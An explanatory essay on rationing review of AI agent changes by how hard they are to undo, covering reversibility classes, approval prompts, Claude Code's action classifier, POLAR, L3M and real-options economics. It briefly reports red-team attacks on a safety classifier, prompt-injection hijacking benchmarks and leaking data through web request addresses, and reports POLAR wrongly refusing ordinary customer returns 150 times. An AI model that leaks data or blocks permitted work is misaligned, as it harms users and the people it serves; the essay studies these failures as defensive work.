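# Ranking AI deployment decisions by how hard they are to undo

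## The four kinds of change and why review has to be rationed

Organisations often change the AI systems they run, and some of the changes turn out to be mistakes. Ranking deployment decisions by how hard they are to undo is a proposed way to choose which changes people should check most carefully before they take effect. The ranking is based on undo-cost, which combines the work of reversing a change that proves wrong, any compensation, and any loss that remains after the repairs. Changes with a high undo-cost get a lot of review, while those an engineer could reverse within a few hours, with nothing lost, get little or none.

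### What people change about an agent

The core of such a system is a model, a program that takes in text or images and produces text in reply. Its output depends on its weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as numerical components that the model learns from data during training. A large model has billions of weights, and inspecting them gives an engineer only limited insight into what the model will do.

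A model by itself only produces output, but it becomes an agent when it is connected to tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system whose tools let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes software. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or a mail account. A permission is the setting that lets an agent use a particular tool, either freely or only after asking. Memory is what an agent saves in one session and reads back in a later one, often as ordinary text in a file, and writing to it doesn't change the model's weights.

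*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the term "harness" for everything around the model: permissions, tools, memory, logs, and any means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a model can do well on a benchmark while its harness gives it far too much access. An organisation can therefore make an agent more dangerous without touching the model, so a list of changes worth reviewing has to include changes to the harness.

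Four kinds of change matter here, and a furniture shop that uses an agent for customer service would make all of them.

Putting an agent into service means giving it real work. On Monday the shop switches on an agent that answers emails about late deliveries, a job that two employees did until Friday.

Updating weights means changing the numbers inside the model, either by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by swapping in a newer model from the supplier. The shop fine-tunes its model on last year's correspondence so its replies sound more like the shop. From then on, every reply to every customer comes from the altered model.

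Writing to memory is the smallest of the four kinds of change. For example, the agent notes that a customer wants deliveries after six, and reads the note the next time the customer writes. The agent usually makes these changes itself, perhaps dozens of times a day, and no manager hears about them.

Granting permission to use a tool widens what the agent may do. The shop's manager lets it issue refunds of up to £50 without asking. This takes her a few seconds and may lead to thousands of refunds. She can withdraw the permission just as quickly, but that won't bring back the money. More generally, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

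### What review costs

Review means any check that comes before a change takes effect. The simplest form is a click. For a long time, Claude Code by default required users to approve each command and each file edit. Clicking is free and takes almost no time, but it requires attention, which people run out of quickly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Many have responded by removing the prompts, which rations review without anyone having planned it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically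 anything.

Having a second person review a change takes more time. Software teams usually do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that wait for a colleague to read and approve them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

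The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while approvals without comment doubled. The company's capacity for careful review therefore seems nearly fixed, even when there is more to review. He and colleagues found no jump in reverted changes, so the thinner review did no damage that their rather coarse measures could detect. The company they studied was unusually favourable to a surge because it was enthusiastic about AI and did not cap spending on it, so other firms may have had a smaller one.

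Many companies send changes to a change approval board, a group from outside the team that must sign off before anything goes live. DORA's *streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, lists two problems with relying on these boards to catch errors. They delay work, and people that far from a change may not understand its implications. The delay can also add risk, because teams that wait a long time for approval save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which have more in them to go wrong. DORA considers it a mistake to treat all changes equally, because reviewers who must look at everything have no time to concentrate on the few changes that need it.

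An automated classifier is a model that reads each proposed action and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic made one the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", and it returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Each check uses little computing, but deeper automated review is more expensive. The service described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* uses a team of agents to review each pull request, which takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A human still gives the final approval.

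At that price, reviewing every pull request in He and colleagues' data would have cost between $2.9 million and $4.9 million, or roughly $3,700 to $6,100 per developer over 28 months. A software company can afford that, but it would not be sensible to pay $15 each time an agent records a delivery preference. Someone also has to read the findings, so these reviews reduce the shortage of human attention but don't end it.

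Outside experts are the scarcest reviewers. Before Anthropic changed its default, the safety company Apollo Research spent a two-week pilot attacking the classifier, and another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. An organisation can arrange that much testing for a major release, but not for every permission a manager grants.

Some software projects already seem to ration review by judgement. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers public projects that merge some changes without any review. Among changes written by agents, these projects merged 69% of changes to tests unreviewed, 41% of changes that only reorganised existing code, and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate varied only from 8% to 14%. Maintainers are probably skipping review of agents' work where they think an error would matter least, but this is an inference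 from merge records, and the projects that use agents to write tests may simply be less strict about review. The overall share of agents' changes that skipped review also fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people.

### One-way and two-way doors

The best-known rule for this kind of rationing comes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's April 2016 letter to shareholders, which Retail Week printed in full. Bezos wrote that some decisions are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible – one-way doors". He called these Type 1 decisions and wanted people to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He thought most decisions were Type 2, or two-way doors: "You can reopen the door and go back through." He wanted individuals with good judgement, or small groups, to make those quickly.

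Bezos was mostly complaining about too much care in the letter, though people often cite it as advice to be careful. Large organisations, he wrote, tend to apply the heavy process to reversible decisions as well, which results in "slowness, unthoughtful risk aversion, failure to experiment sufficiently, and consequently diminished invention". He addressed the opposite mistake in a footnote, which Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?* reproduces. Companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions by the light process, he wrote, die out before they get large, though he admitted to some survivorship bias there. In the next year's letter, on Amazon's site, he asked of two-way doors "so what if you're wrong?" and suggested deciding with about 70% of the information one would like to have. Andy Jassy, his successor as chief executive, still presented the two doors as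 company philosophy in Amazon's letter for 2024.

The rule is one very successful executive's reflection, and he offered no comparison with companies that decide differently, so none of this is evidence that it works. It also fits AI systems imperfectly. Bezos's one-way doors are consequential as well as irreversible, and he gave no advice about decisions that are permanent but trivial, such as a slightly clumsy email already sent. He sorted decisions into two categories, but how hard a decision is to undo is a matter of degree. He also assumed that people notice when a decision turns out badly. In his later letter he made this a condition, asking managers to be good at recognising bad decisions quickly. An agent's faulty memory entry, however, may go unnoticed for months.

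Still, the reduction in review he was after could be large. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents on its public service, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an organisation whose agents take a thousand actions a day would have eight to review carefully. The figure should be treated with some caution, because a model did the classifying and looked at each action alone, while a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody can undo. It also covers only actions, which fall under just one of the four kinds of change.

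### Rival rules, and what the proposal assumes

Besides ranking changes by how hard they are to undo, an organisation could rank them in at least three other ways: by severity (how bad the harm would be if things went wrong), by likelihood (how probable an error is), or by expected loss (severity multiplied by likelihood). Bengio and colleagues lean towards combining the two when they describe institutions acting in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks.

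The rules give different rankings in ordinary cases. Suppose the furniture shop estimates that the refund permission has a one in ten chance of going wrong and would then cost £2,000 to fix. Letting the agent write to the entire customer list has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, but a message that exposed people's addresses would cost £50,000 in compensation and lost business. The mailing list ranks first by undo-cost, while the refund permission ranks first by both likelihood and expected loss (£200 against £50).

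Severity and undo-cost diverge less often, but a severe action can still be easy to undo. If an agent wipes every price from the shop's website, the harm is severe, but an engineer with an hour-old copy can restore the prices before many customers notice. In practice, people tend to blend the two. When Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10, 0 was a fully reversible action on the user's own machine and 10 was company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a firm's source code, so ranking by a scale like that already means ranking partly by undo-cost.

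Most people who favour considering reversibility don't make it the only criterion. Waghmare and Sufi explicitly decline to replace severity with reversibility, because an action that someone can later remedy may still do serious harm in the meantime. Shi and DiFranzo would place checks before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, and also where uncertainty is high or the action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

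For undo-cost to earn the leading role, three things have to be true:

1. People can judge undo-cost before the change takes effect. This is harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on backups, on who has seen the result, and on what colleagues have done since.
2. Irreversibility deserves extra caution, over and above the size of the loss. Without this, an organisation could count a permanent loss at its full value, multiply by the likelihood, and rank by expected loss. Undo-cost would then be one input to the sum.
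3. Review reduces the chance of error, and does so for the changes that are hardest to undo. This one is easy to take for granted, yet in Anthropic's own experiment people clicking through prompts stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. If a check stops few errors, the better response to a change with a high undo-cost may be to find a cheaper way of undoing it, or to leave it alone.

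## What counts as undoing a change

Suppose the furniture shop's agent cancels the wrong order. If an employee notices within a minute, she can reopen the order and everything is as it was before. By the next day, the shop may have sold that sofa to someone else, so she offers the customer a similar one with £40 off and delivery a week later. After a month, the customer has furnished the room from another shop, so the employee has nothing left to offer and the shop has lost the customer. The same mistake becomes harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

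Reopening the order is restoration, which returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the change. Getting the substitute sofa is compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded cost. Residue is whatever stays changed afterwards, in this case the £40 and the week's wait. An effect is irreversible if no available action can restore the previous state or compensate for the effect.

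These terms only make sense relative to a particular state, someone with the authority to act, and a time. The state matters because someone has to decide what counts as back to normal. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo commands on a database, they compared its tables and rows and ignored the layout of the file on disk, so an "exact" undo restored the tables and rows but not necessarily the file's layout. Authority matters because the shop's manager may be able to reopen an order that the agent can only cancel. Time matters because backups expire, refund periods end and other people carry on working, any of which can close the undo window.

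Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the full prior state, in a version history or a copy made before the change. Second, the principal, meaning whoever's authority is in question, must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. An audit log might contain the full prior state, for example, but an agent might not have permission to restore it. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

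### Compensation and its history

Compensation is an old idea in database research. A database normally groups changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. It can discard the transaction at any point before it finishes. This suits short jobs better than long ones, because a long transaction would hold up everyone else's work. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job, which they called a saga, into short transactions and pairing each with a compensating transaction. If the fourth transaction fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the third, second and first.

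*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes a 2025 system called SagaLLM that applies the saga pattern to agents. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while it plans a task, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Like any saga, it can recover from a failure only if someone or something notices it and each finished step has a compensating action.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, also start from sagas. They sort agents' actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and the rest. They then prove that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice because it implies that a more capable model still can't unsend an email. An organisation that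 wants an agent's work to be easier to undo has to change the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service or by leaving the irreversible steps until the end of a task.

### The five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi's own scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy for what an agent may do by itself.

| Class | What it covers | Default policy |
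|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes, as when an agent reads a file | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Go ahead, and tell the user afterwards |
| R2, compensable | Some other step, such as a refund, leads to an outcome the principal accepts, and its cost is limited and can be known beforehand | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget approved in advance |
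| R3, hard to recover | Putting things right takes another person, an outside procedure or effort with no known limit; so does any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state count here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, and other effects that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act autonomously |

The last policy allows an R4 action if a person authorises it. When an action has several effects, it takes the class of the effect that is hardest to undo, and a tool the classifier doesn't recognise is classed as R4. An organisation can move an action to a lower class by arranging a backup. Overwriting a private file might become R1 if a copy exists before the agent writes, but if the copying fails, the action returns to its original class. The classifier only checks that someone has declared and confirmed the backup. It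 doesn't make the copy and can't tell whether it is complete.

R3 combines two different things, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Most of the class is defined by how much effort recovery takes, but it also includes all changes to access, even those the principal could reverse in seconds. By the definition of undo-cost used here, a permission that the manager can withdraw before any agent has used it would rank near the bottom.

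The classes also assume that a tool does what the agent asked. They don't account for bugs, so an action in a low class could still be hard to undo if, for example, a bug makes the tool delete the wrong folder.

### Undo commands that fail

Many programs have an undo command, but its existence doesn't prove that a change is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo commands on small, artificial cases chosen to probe particular claims. Their results can therefore refute a claim that a command always works, but can't show how often it fails in practice.

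In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and then someone undid the agent's edit. The tests used four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions, even when the two had edited separate paragraphs. A three-way merge compares the saved copy with both later versions and removes only the agent's change. It preserved the colleague's paragraph in all four versions, but when both edits fell on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. Someone then has to resolve the conflict by hand, which is slower but loses nothing.

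The same thing happened with a database. An agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the agent undoes its work by deleting the table, which deletes the new row too. The database then matches its original state, so a check that only compares before and after would count this as a success. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later work as a separate requirement. They also found that undoing a change can leave residue even when there is no later work. If the table numbers its rows automatically, the database creates a second, internal table to keep count, and this empty table remains after the first is deleted.

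The database's rollback command could not undo changes made by a different tool, which edits existing rows. The tool committed each change before it returned its result, so there was no open transaction to roll back. The testers could write back the old values if they had saved them and nobody had changed the same row since.

An undo can fail more subtly in Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code. When a developer combines two lines of work, Git keeps markers noting that a merge is in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent commit (save) such a merge and then undo it with the documented command, a soft reset. The reset restored the files and the list of changes ready to save, but the merge markers were missing in both versions of the test. A developer who then saves the work again would get an ordinary commit, with no record that it joins two lines. For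 an ordinary commit, the same command restored everything they measured, so the label R1 fits most commits but not this merge commit.

Timing can also make an undo command reverse the wrong change. If a colleague commits after the agent does, a command to undo the latest commit removes the colleague's and leaves the agent's in place.

Closing a browser tab varies more than any of the other actions in how hard it is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. The exact text returned in Chromium and Firefox, but the box was empty in Safari. With a rich text editor, which offers bold type and bullet points, the draft was lost in all three. If the page saved the draft locally at every keystroke, it came back in all three. The researchers controlled Safari by a different method from the other two, so the browser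 itself may not explain the difference, but either way the words "close tab" aren't enough to tell how hard the action is to undo.

### Why deleting a message doesn't undo it

A message that someone has read fails the requirement about outsiders, and restoring a backup doesn't change that. If the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop may be able to delete the email from its server or even from the recipient's inbox, but the recipient still knows the address. Deleting the email helps by stopping other people from reading it, but it only limits the residue. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 and don't allow an organisation to lower that class while the action still discloses something.

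Zhai and colleagues appear to disagree. They list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Much depends on the email's content, though. A correction works fairly well if the email gave the wrong delivery day, but it does nothing about the leaked address.

They also judge compensation by whether the result is acceptable under the user's revised instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the principal accepts the difference. Neither test depends on whether the person who received the email, or the one whose address it contained, accepts the result, although much of the remaining effect may fall on them.

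Many ordinary changes send a notification as a side effect. Waghmare and Sufi classify such changes by how recoverable the main change is and ignore the notification, but they concede that someone who counted every notification as a disclosure would put them in higher classes.

### Judging undo-cost in advance

To rank changes by how hard they are to undo, someone has to judge each change before it takes effect. The largest attempt so far is Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which classifies 536 tools from 20 servers (programs that offer tools to agents). They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and all of the labels are still marked as drafts. The registry has 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

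Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in the top class, and the ranking doesn't show which of those deserve the most attention. Even so, most of what agents do may be reversible. Agents may use the harmless tools far more often, and in Anthropic's count of actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The closest existing alternative to the registry is a set of labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that they cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a server leaves out a hint, the standard defaults to the riskiest answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the standard's July revision.

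None of the four hints shows whether anyone can undo the action. The closest is the destructive hint, which Model Context Protocol's developer documentation contrasts with updates that only add something. But a sent email only adds something, and nobody can take it back. The hints also come from whoever wrote the server, who may be careless or dishonest, so under the standard, client software must not trust them unless it trusts the server.

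Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and compared the results with the registry's labels for the 481 tools where they could. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of them and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable, because no combination of hints translates into R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the user sees an approval prompt. Using the hints would add a prompt for 41 tools that the registry would allow to run without one, and remove it for 20 where the registry requires one, including 14 that the registry labels irreversible. Because the registry's labels are themselves drafts, these figures can't show which classification is right.

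To check the labels, Sufi, one of the two coauthors, reviewed 150 tools and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This wasn't an independent test. He approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings, and nobody else rated the tools.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools it had placed in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 he rated from the other three classes. He agreed about only one of the 31 tools classed as R1 (restorable). The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate is lower than it would be on a typical mix. Reweighting his ratings to the registry's actual proportions gives a match of about 74%. But agreement was lowest on R1, the class where the scheme is supposed to save people's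 time by letting an agent make changes without asking first.

### What the classes would have changed

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how their scheme would affect the number of approval prompts. They took 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worked out where each of several rules would have interrupted the agent. The runs came from two benchmarks, one that simulates customer service and one that tests whether malicious text can hijack an agent. The tested version of their scheme includes a session guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

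The most important comparison is with a much cruder rule that prompts the user before every write. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the crude rule produced 1,895 prompts and the session guard 1,904. The guard needed fewer prompts in four runs, more in nine and the same number in 1,196, so overall it saved users no work. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which made up most of those runs, the two rules produced identical prompt counts.

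The guard's advantage over the crude rule was its coverage of attacks. Of the 29 successful attacks that the researchers could tie to a particular action, the guard would have stopped for approval at all 29, and the crude rule at 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data, since the address an agent requests can itself carry information out. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, the guard also covered only 18. A rule that prompted only for high-severity actions needed 1,087 prompts in the runs without attacks and covered nine of the 29.

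These results are weaker evidence against the scheme than they may seem. The replay included no pre-approved budget for R2 actions, which might have removed many prompts. Its simulated backups removed only one prompt from the runs without attacks, because few of the agents' actions were edits to private files. Nobody answered the prompts, and the replay continued through the recorded run whatever a user might have refused, so it can't show how much harm the guard would have prevented.

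### Searching for a way back

A program could look for a sequence of further actions that would reverse a given action, so that people wouldn't have to label each one by hand. Researchers in automated planning have long defined an action as reversible if some sequence of other actions leads back to the state before it.

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made this a matter of degree. In a paper revised in 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making states harder to reach. In simplified form, their relative reachability penalty is

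$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\bigl(0,\; R(b,s) - R(c,s)\bigr)$$

Here *c* is the current state, *b* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and *S* is the set of all possible states. *R(x, s)* measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 (it can't get there) to 1 (it is already there). Suppose an agent in a simulated house breaks a vase. It can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so each of those states adds to the penalty. Moving the vase to another shelf adds almost nothing, because the agent can move it back. The formula works in small simulated worlds, but no one can list every possible state of a furniture shop.

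Learned reset policies don't need the list. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to do a task and also to return to its starting position. The agent learns to estimate how likely it is to get back, and it abandons a move if the estimate drops too low. Learning this takes a lot of practice, including failed attempts, which are acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a system that handles customers' orders.

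POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, goes back to searching, with people supplying the knowledge. It works as follows:

1. For every tool that changes something, a human curator writes down how its effect could be reversed. The options are an exact inverse, a change that reverses itself under some condition, a compensation with a named loss, the use of something that nobody can replace, and an effect outside the system.
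2. Before the agent makes a call, POLAR rebuilds the current state of the world from the database and from the record of earlier calls.
3. It works backwards through the proposed actions, most recent first, and tries to assemble a full sequence of reversing steps.
4. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores whatever confidence the curator gave it. A compensation scores that confidence multiplied by the share that isn't lost, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 would give 0.81. Irreplaceable uses and outside effects score 0.
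5. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if that is below 0.80 or if it found no complete sequence.

The airline tasks show why the curator's categories matter. No airline tool has an exact inverse, because booking a cancelled flight again produces a new reservation number. That is compensation with a small residue, which POLAR can accept. Because POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, ten compensations that each lose a tenth get the same score as one, although the undo-cost is about ten times as high. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

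Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models got worse at those tasks, and five of the six got worse at retail. With one model, POLAR blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times, though returning goods is a normal customer request.

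The search also may not have contributed anything. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. There weren't any, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better on this benchmark when something stops it from acting. The benchmark measures completed tasks, not harm, and the researchers never ran the reversing sequences to see whether they worked.

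### Working out the class from a tool's effects

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe the system of that name, which they built at Amazon to run agents. It starts from what a tool can affect, which is limited to a fixed set of channels, such as writing files, pushing code to another machine or fetching web pages. Each channel has an undo ceiling, the most that anyone can promise about reversing its effects. The ceilings run from read-only through reversible and agent-reversible (the agent's own state can go back, though outsiders may have seen the change) to irreversible.

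L3M looks up the most favourable label that each of a tool's channels allows and takes the least favourable of these. A tool that reads and writes files is reversible because L3M saves the old contents before each write. Adding an unrestricted network connection would make it irreversible. A developer may label a tool as harder to undo than this, but L3M won't start if any tool is labelled as easier to undo than its channels allow.

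People still have to judge where to set the ceilings, but only for around 25 main channels, however many tools developers build on top of them. For some channels, a computer-checked proof also shows that reversing an operation restores the earlier state. The proof for files assumes that Git returns the data it stored, and the saved copies last only until Git clears out old data, so this guarantee has an undo window too.

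However, the final ranking reflects prior consent as well as how hard a change is to undo. L3M calls a tool "tame", and lets the agent use it without review, if its effects are reversible or if a person has limited its reach in advance. Pushing code to an approved destination is tame, even though nobody can recall code that others have already copied, because the person is taken to have accepted the risk when they approved the destination. This may be sensible, but an organisation that read "tame" as "easy to undo" would be mistaken.

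Eisenach and colleagues measured how much the restriction lowers an agent's success rate on 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. The rate was 27.0% with only tame tools and 41.7% when the agent also had a shell, which runs almost any command, and no review. Claude Code reached 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks off, so part of the shortfall comes from L3M itself, which its developers hadn't tuned.

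A shell is hard to classify by what it can touch, because one command may list files and the next may delete them. L3M gives the whole tool the worst class and sends every shell command to a second model for review, which added a median of 8.6 seconds per command. The agent can dispute the reviewer's verdict, and only unresolved disagreements would go to a person. About 90% of the reviewed commands were ultimately judged safe, and 2.4% ended in unresolved disagreement.

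## The value of keeping the option to change course

When a change is permanent and the decision could wait, it can be a mistake to go ahead just because the expected gains outweigh the expected losses, since someone who waits may learn something that would have changed their mind. Economists use real-options theory to estimate what that possibility is worth. An option is a chance to do something later without having to do it, and a "real" option concerns a practical step, such as building a factory, instead of a financial one, such as buying shares. The theory helps settle whether irreversible changes deserve more caution than the size of the possible loss would justify.

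### Forests and factories

The idea comes from decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect the decision to develop. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the basic case. An owner can develop a piece of land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and choose again later, knowing by then what the land is worth in each use. An owner who ignores the chance to choose with that knowledge, and plans as if each uncertain benefit will equal its average, undervalues preservation.

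Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion in the same year. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if they have no dislike of risk. He called this the irreversibility effect, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies preferences under which it fails. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) then showed that the extra value is the value of information to an owner who has left the land alone, since an owner who has already built on it can't use the information.

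Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They started from the call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory is in much the same position, because it can pay the building cost now or later, and it gives up the option once it pays.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building at once has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, has an expected profit of $386 in today's money, even though the firm loses a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit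 of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

### Deploying now or waiting

Suppose the furniture shop is considering letting an agent handle all its orders. Starting now would save £2,000 in wages straight away. After a few months, the arrangement will either work well and gain the shop a further £10,000, or work badly and lose it £12,000 through wrong deliveries and lost customers. The manager puts the chance of a good result at 0.6. Assume for now that she will find out which result to expect even if she waits, perhaps from other shops that use the same agent.

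If nobody can undo the deployment, starting now is worth, in thousands of pounds,

$$2 + 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 3.2$$

This is positive, so the simple rule favours going ahead. But if the manager waits, she gives up the 2 and deploys only if the news is good, which is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Waiting is therefore better, although deploying now has a positive expected value.

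Now suppose the shop can undo a bad deployment at a cost of *U*, which replaces the loss of 12. Deploying now is then worth

$$2 + 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4U = 8 - 0.4U$$

This is more than 6 only when *U* is below 5.

| Cost of undoing a bad deployment | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6 | Deploy |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6 | Deploy |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6 | Either |
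| 8 | 4.8 | 6 | Wait |
| 12 or more | 3.2 | 6 | Wait |

Above 12, undoing the deployment would cost more than the loss itself, so the shop would just accept the loss.

The shop must weigh a certain loss of 2 from waiting against a 0.4 chance of having to pay *U* if it deploys now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule, which is to invest only when deferring a project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If undoing costs nothing, there is no reason to wait for information. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the general point that when investment is reversible, uncertainty does not affect its timing, and the firm need only compare today's net revenue with today's cost of capital. If *U* is zero, the shop should deploy because it earns 2 now, however poor the later prospects are.

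The likelihood of failure matters as much as how hard the deployment is to undo. Suppose the chance of a bad result is 0.1 instead of 0.4. Deploying irreversibly is then worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9, so the manager should deploy, even though the change is just as hard to undo as before. With these gains and losses, she should wait only if the chance of a bad result is above one in six. Arrow and Fisher had already warned that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote that passage against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

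The table's values also hold only if the shop notices a bad deployment in time to undo it. If *U* is 2 but the shop has only a 50% chance of noticing in time, the value of deploying now falls from 7.2 to 5.2, and waiting becomes the better choice. A long delay in noticing a problem can therefore make a change that is easy to undo as risky as one that is hard to undo.

### Two measures of option value

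Economists use the term "option value" for two quantities, and in this example they have different sizes.

Quasi-option value, a concept from the work on land, is the difference between the value of waiting and learning and the value of waiting without learning. If the manager waited but learned nothing, she would later face the same odds without the early saving, so deploying would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting and learning is worth 6, so the quasi-option value is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, which is also the expected loss that the information lets her avoid.

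The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the difference between the best she can do if she is allowed to wait and the best she can do if she must decide now or never. She can get 6 if she is allowed to wait, but would deploy and get 3.2 if she isn't, so the option value is 2.8.

Fisher argued that these were formally the same quantity. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that they aren't. The missing part is the pure postponement value, or what the shop would gain or lose by delaying without learning anything. Here that is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, so

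$$\underbrace{2.8}_{\text{Dixit-Pindyck}} = \underbrace{4.8}_{\text{quasi-option}} + \underbrace{(-2)}_{\text{pure postponement}}$$

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that this equation holds when waiting is the best choice if the decision-maker expects to learn more, and going ahead is the best choice if the decision is now or never. Both conditions are met here.

Confusing the quasi-option value with the Dixit-Pindyck value can lead to a wrong decision. When the chance of a bad result is only 0.1, the quasi-option value is still 1.2, because information would still help a shop that had waited. But the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, and the shop shouldn't wait. Traeger shows that a positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough reason to postpone a project, but a positive quasi-option value is not. The firm has to add the quasi-option value to what the project would be worth if done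 later without learning, then compare the total with the value of acting now. In the original example, the total is 4.8 + 1.2 = 6, which is more than the 3.2 from acting now, so the shop should wait.

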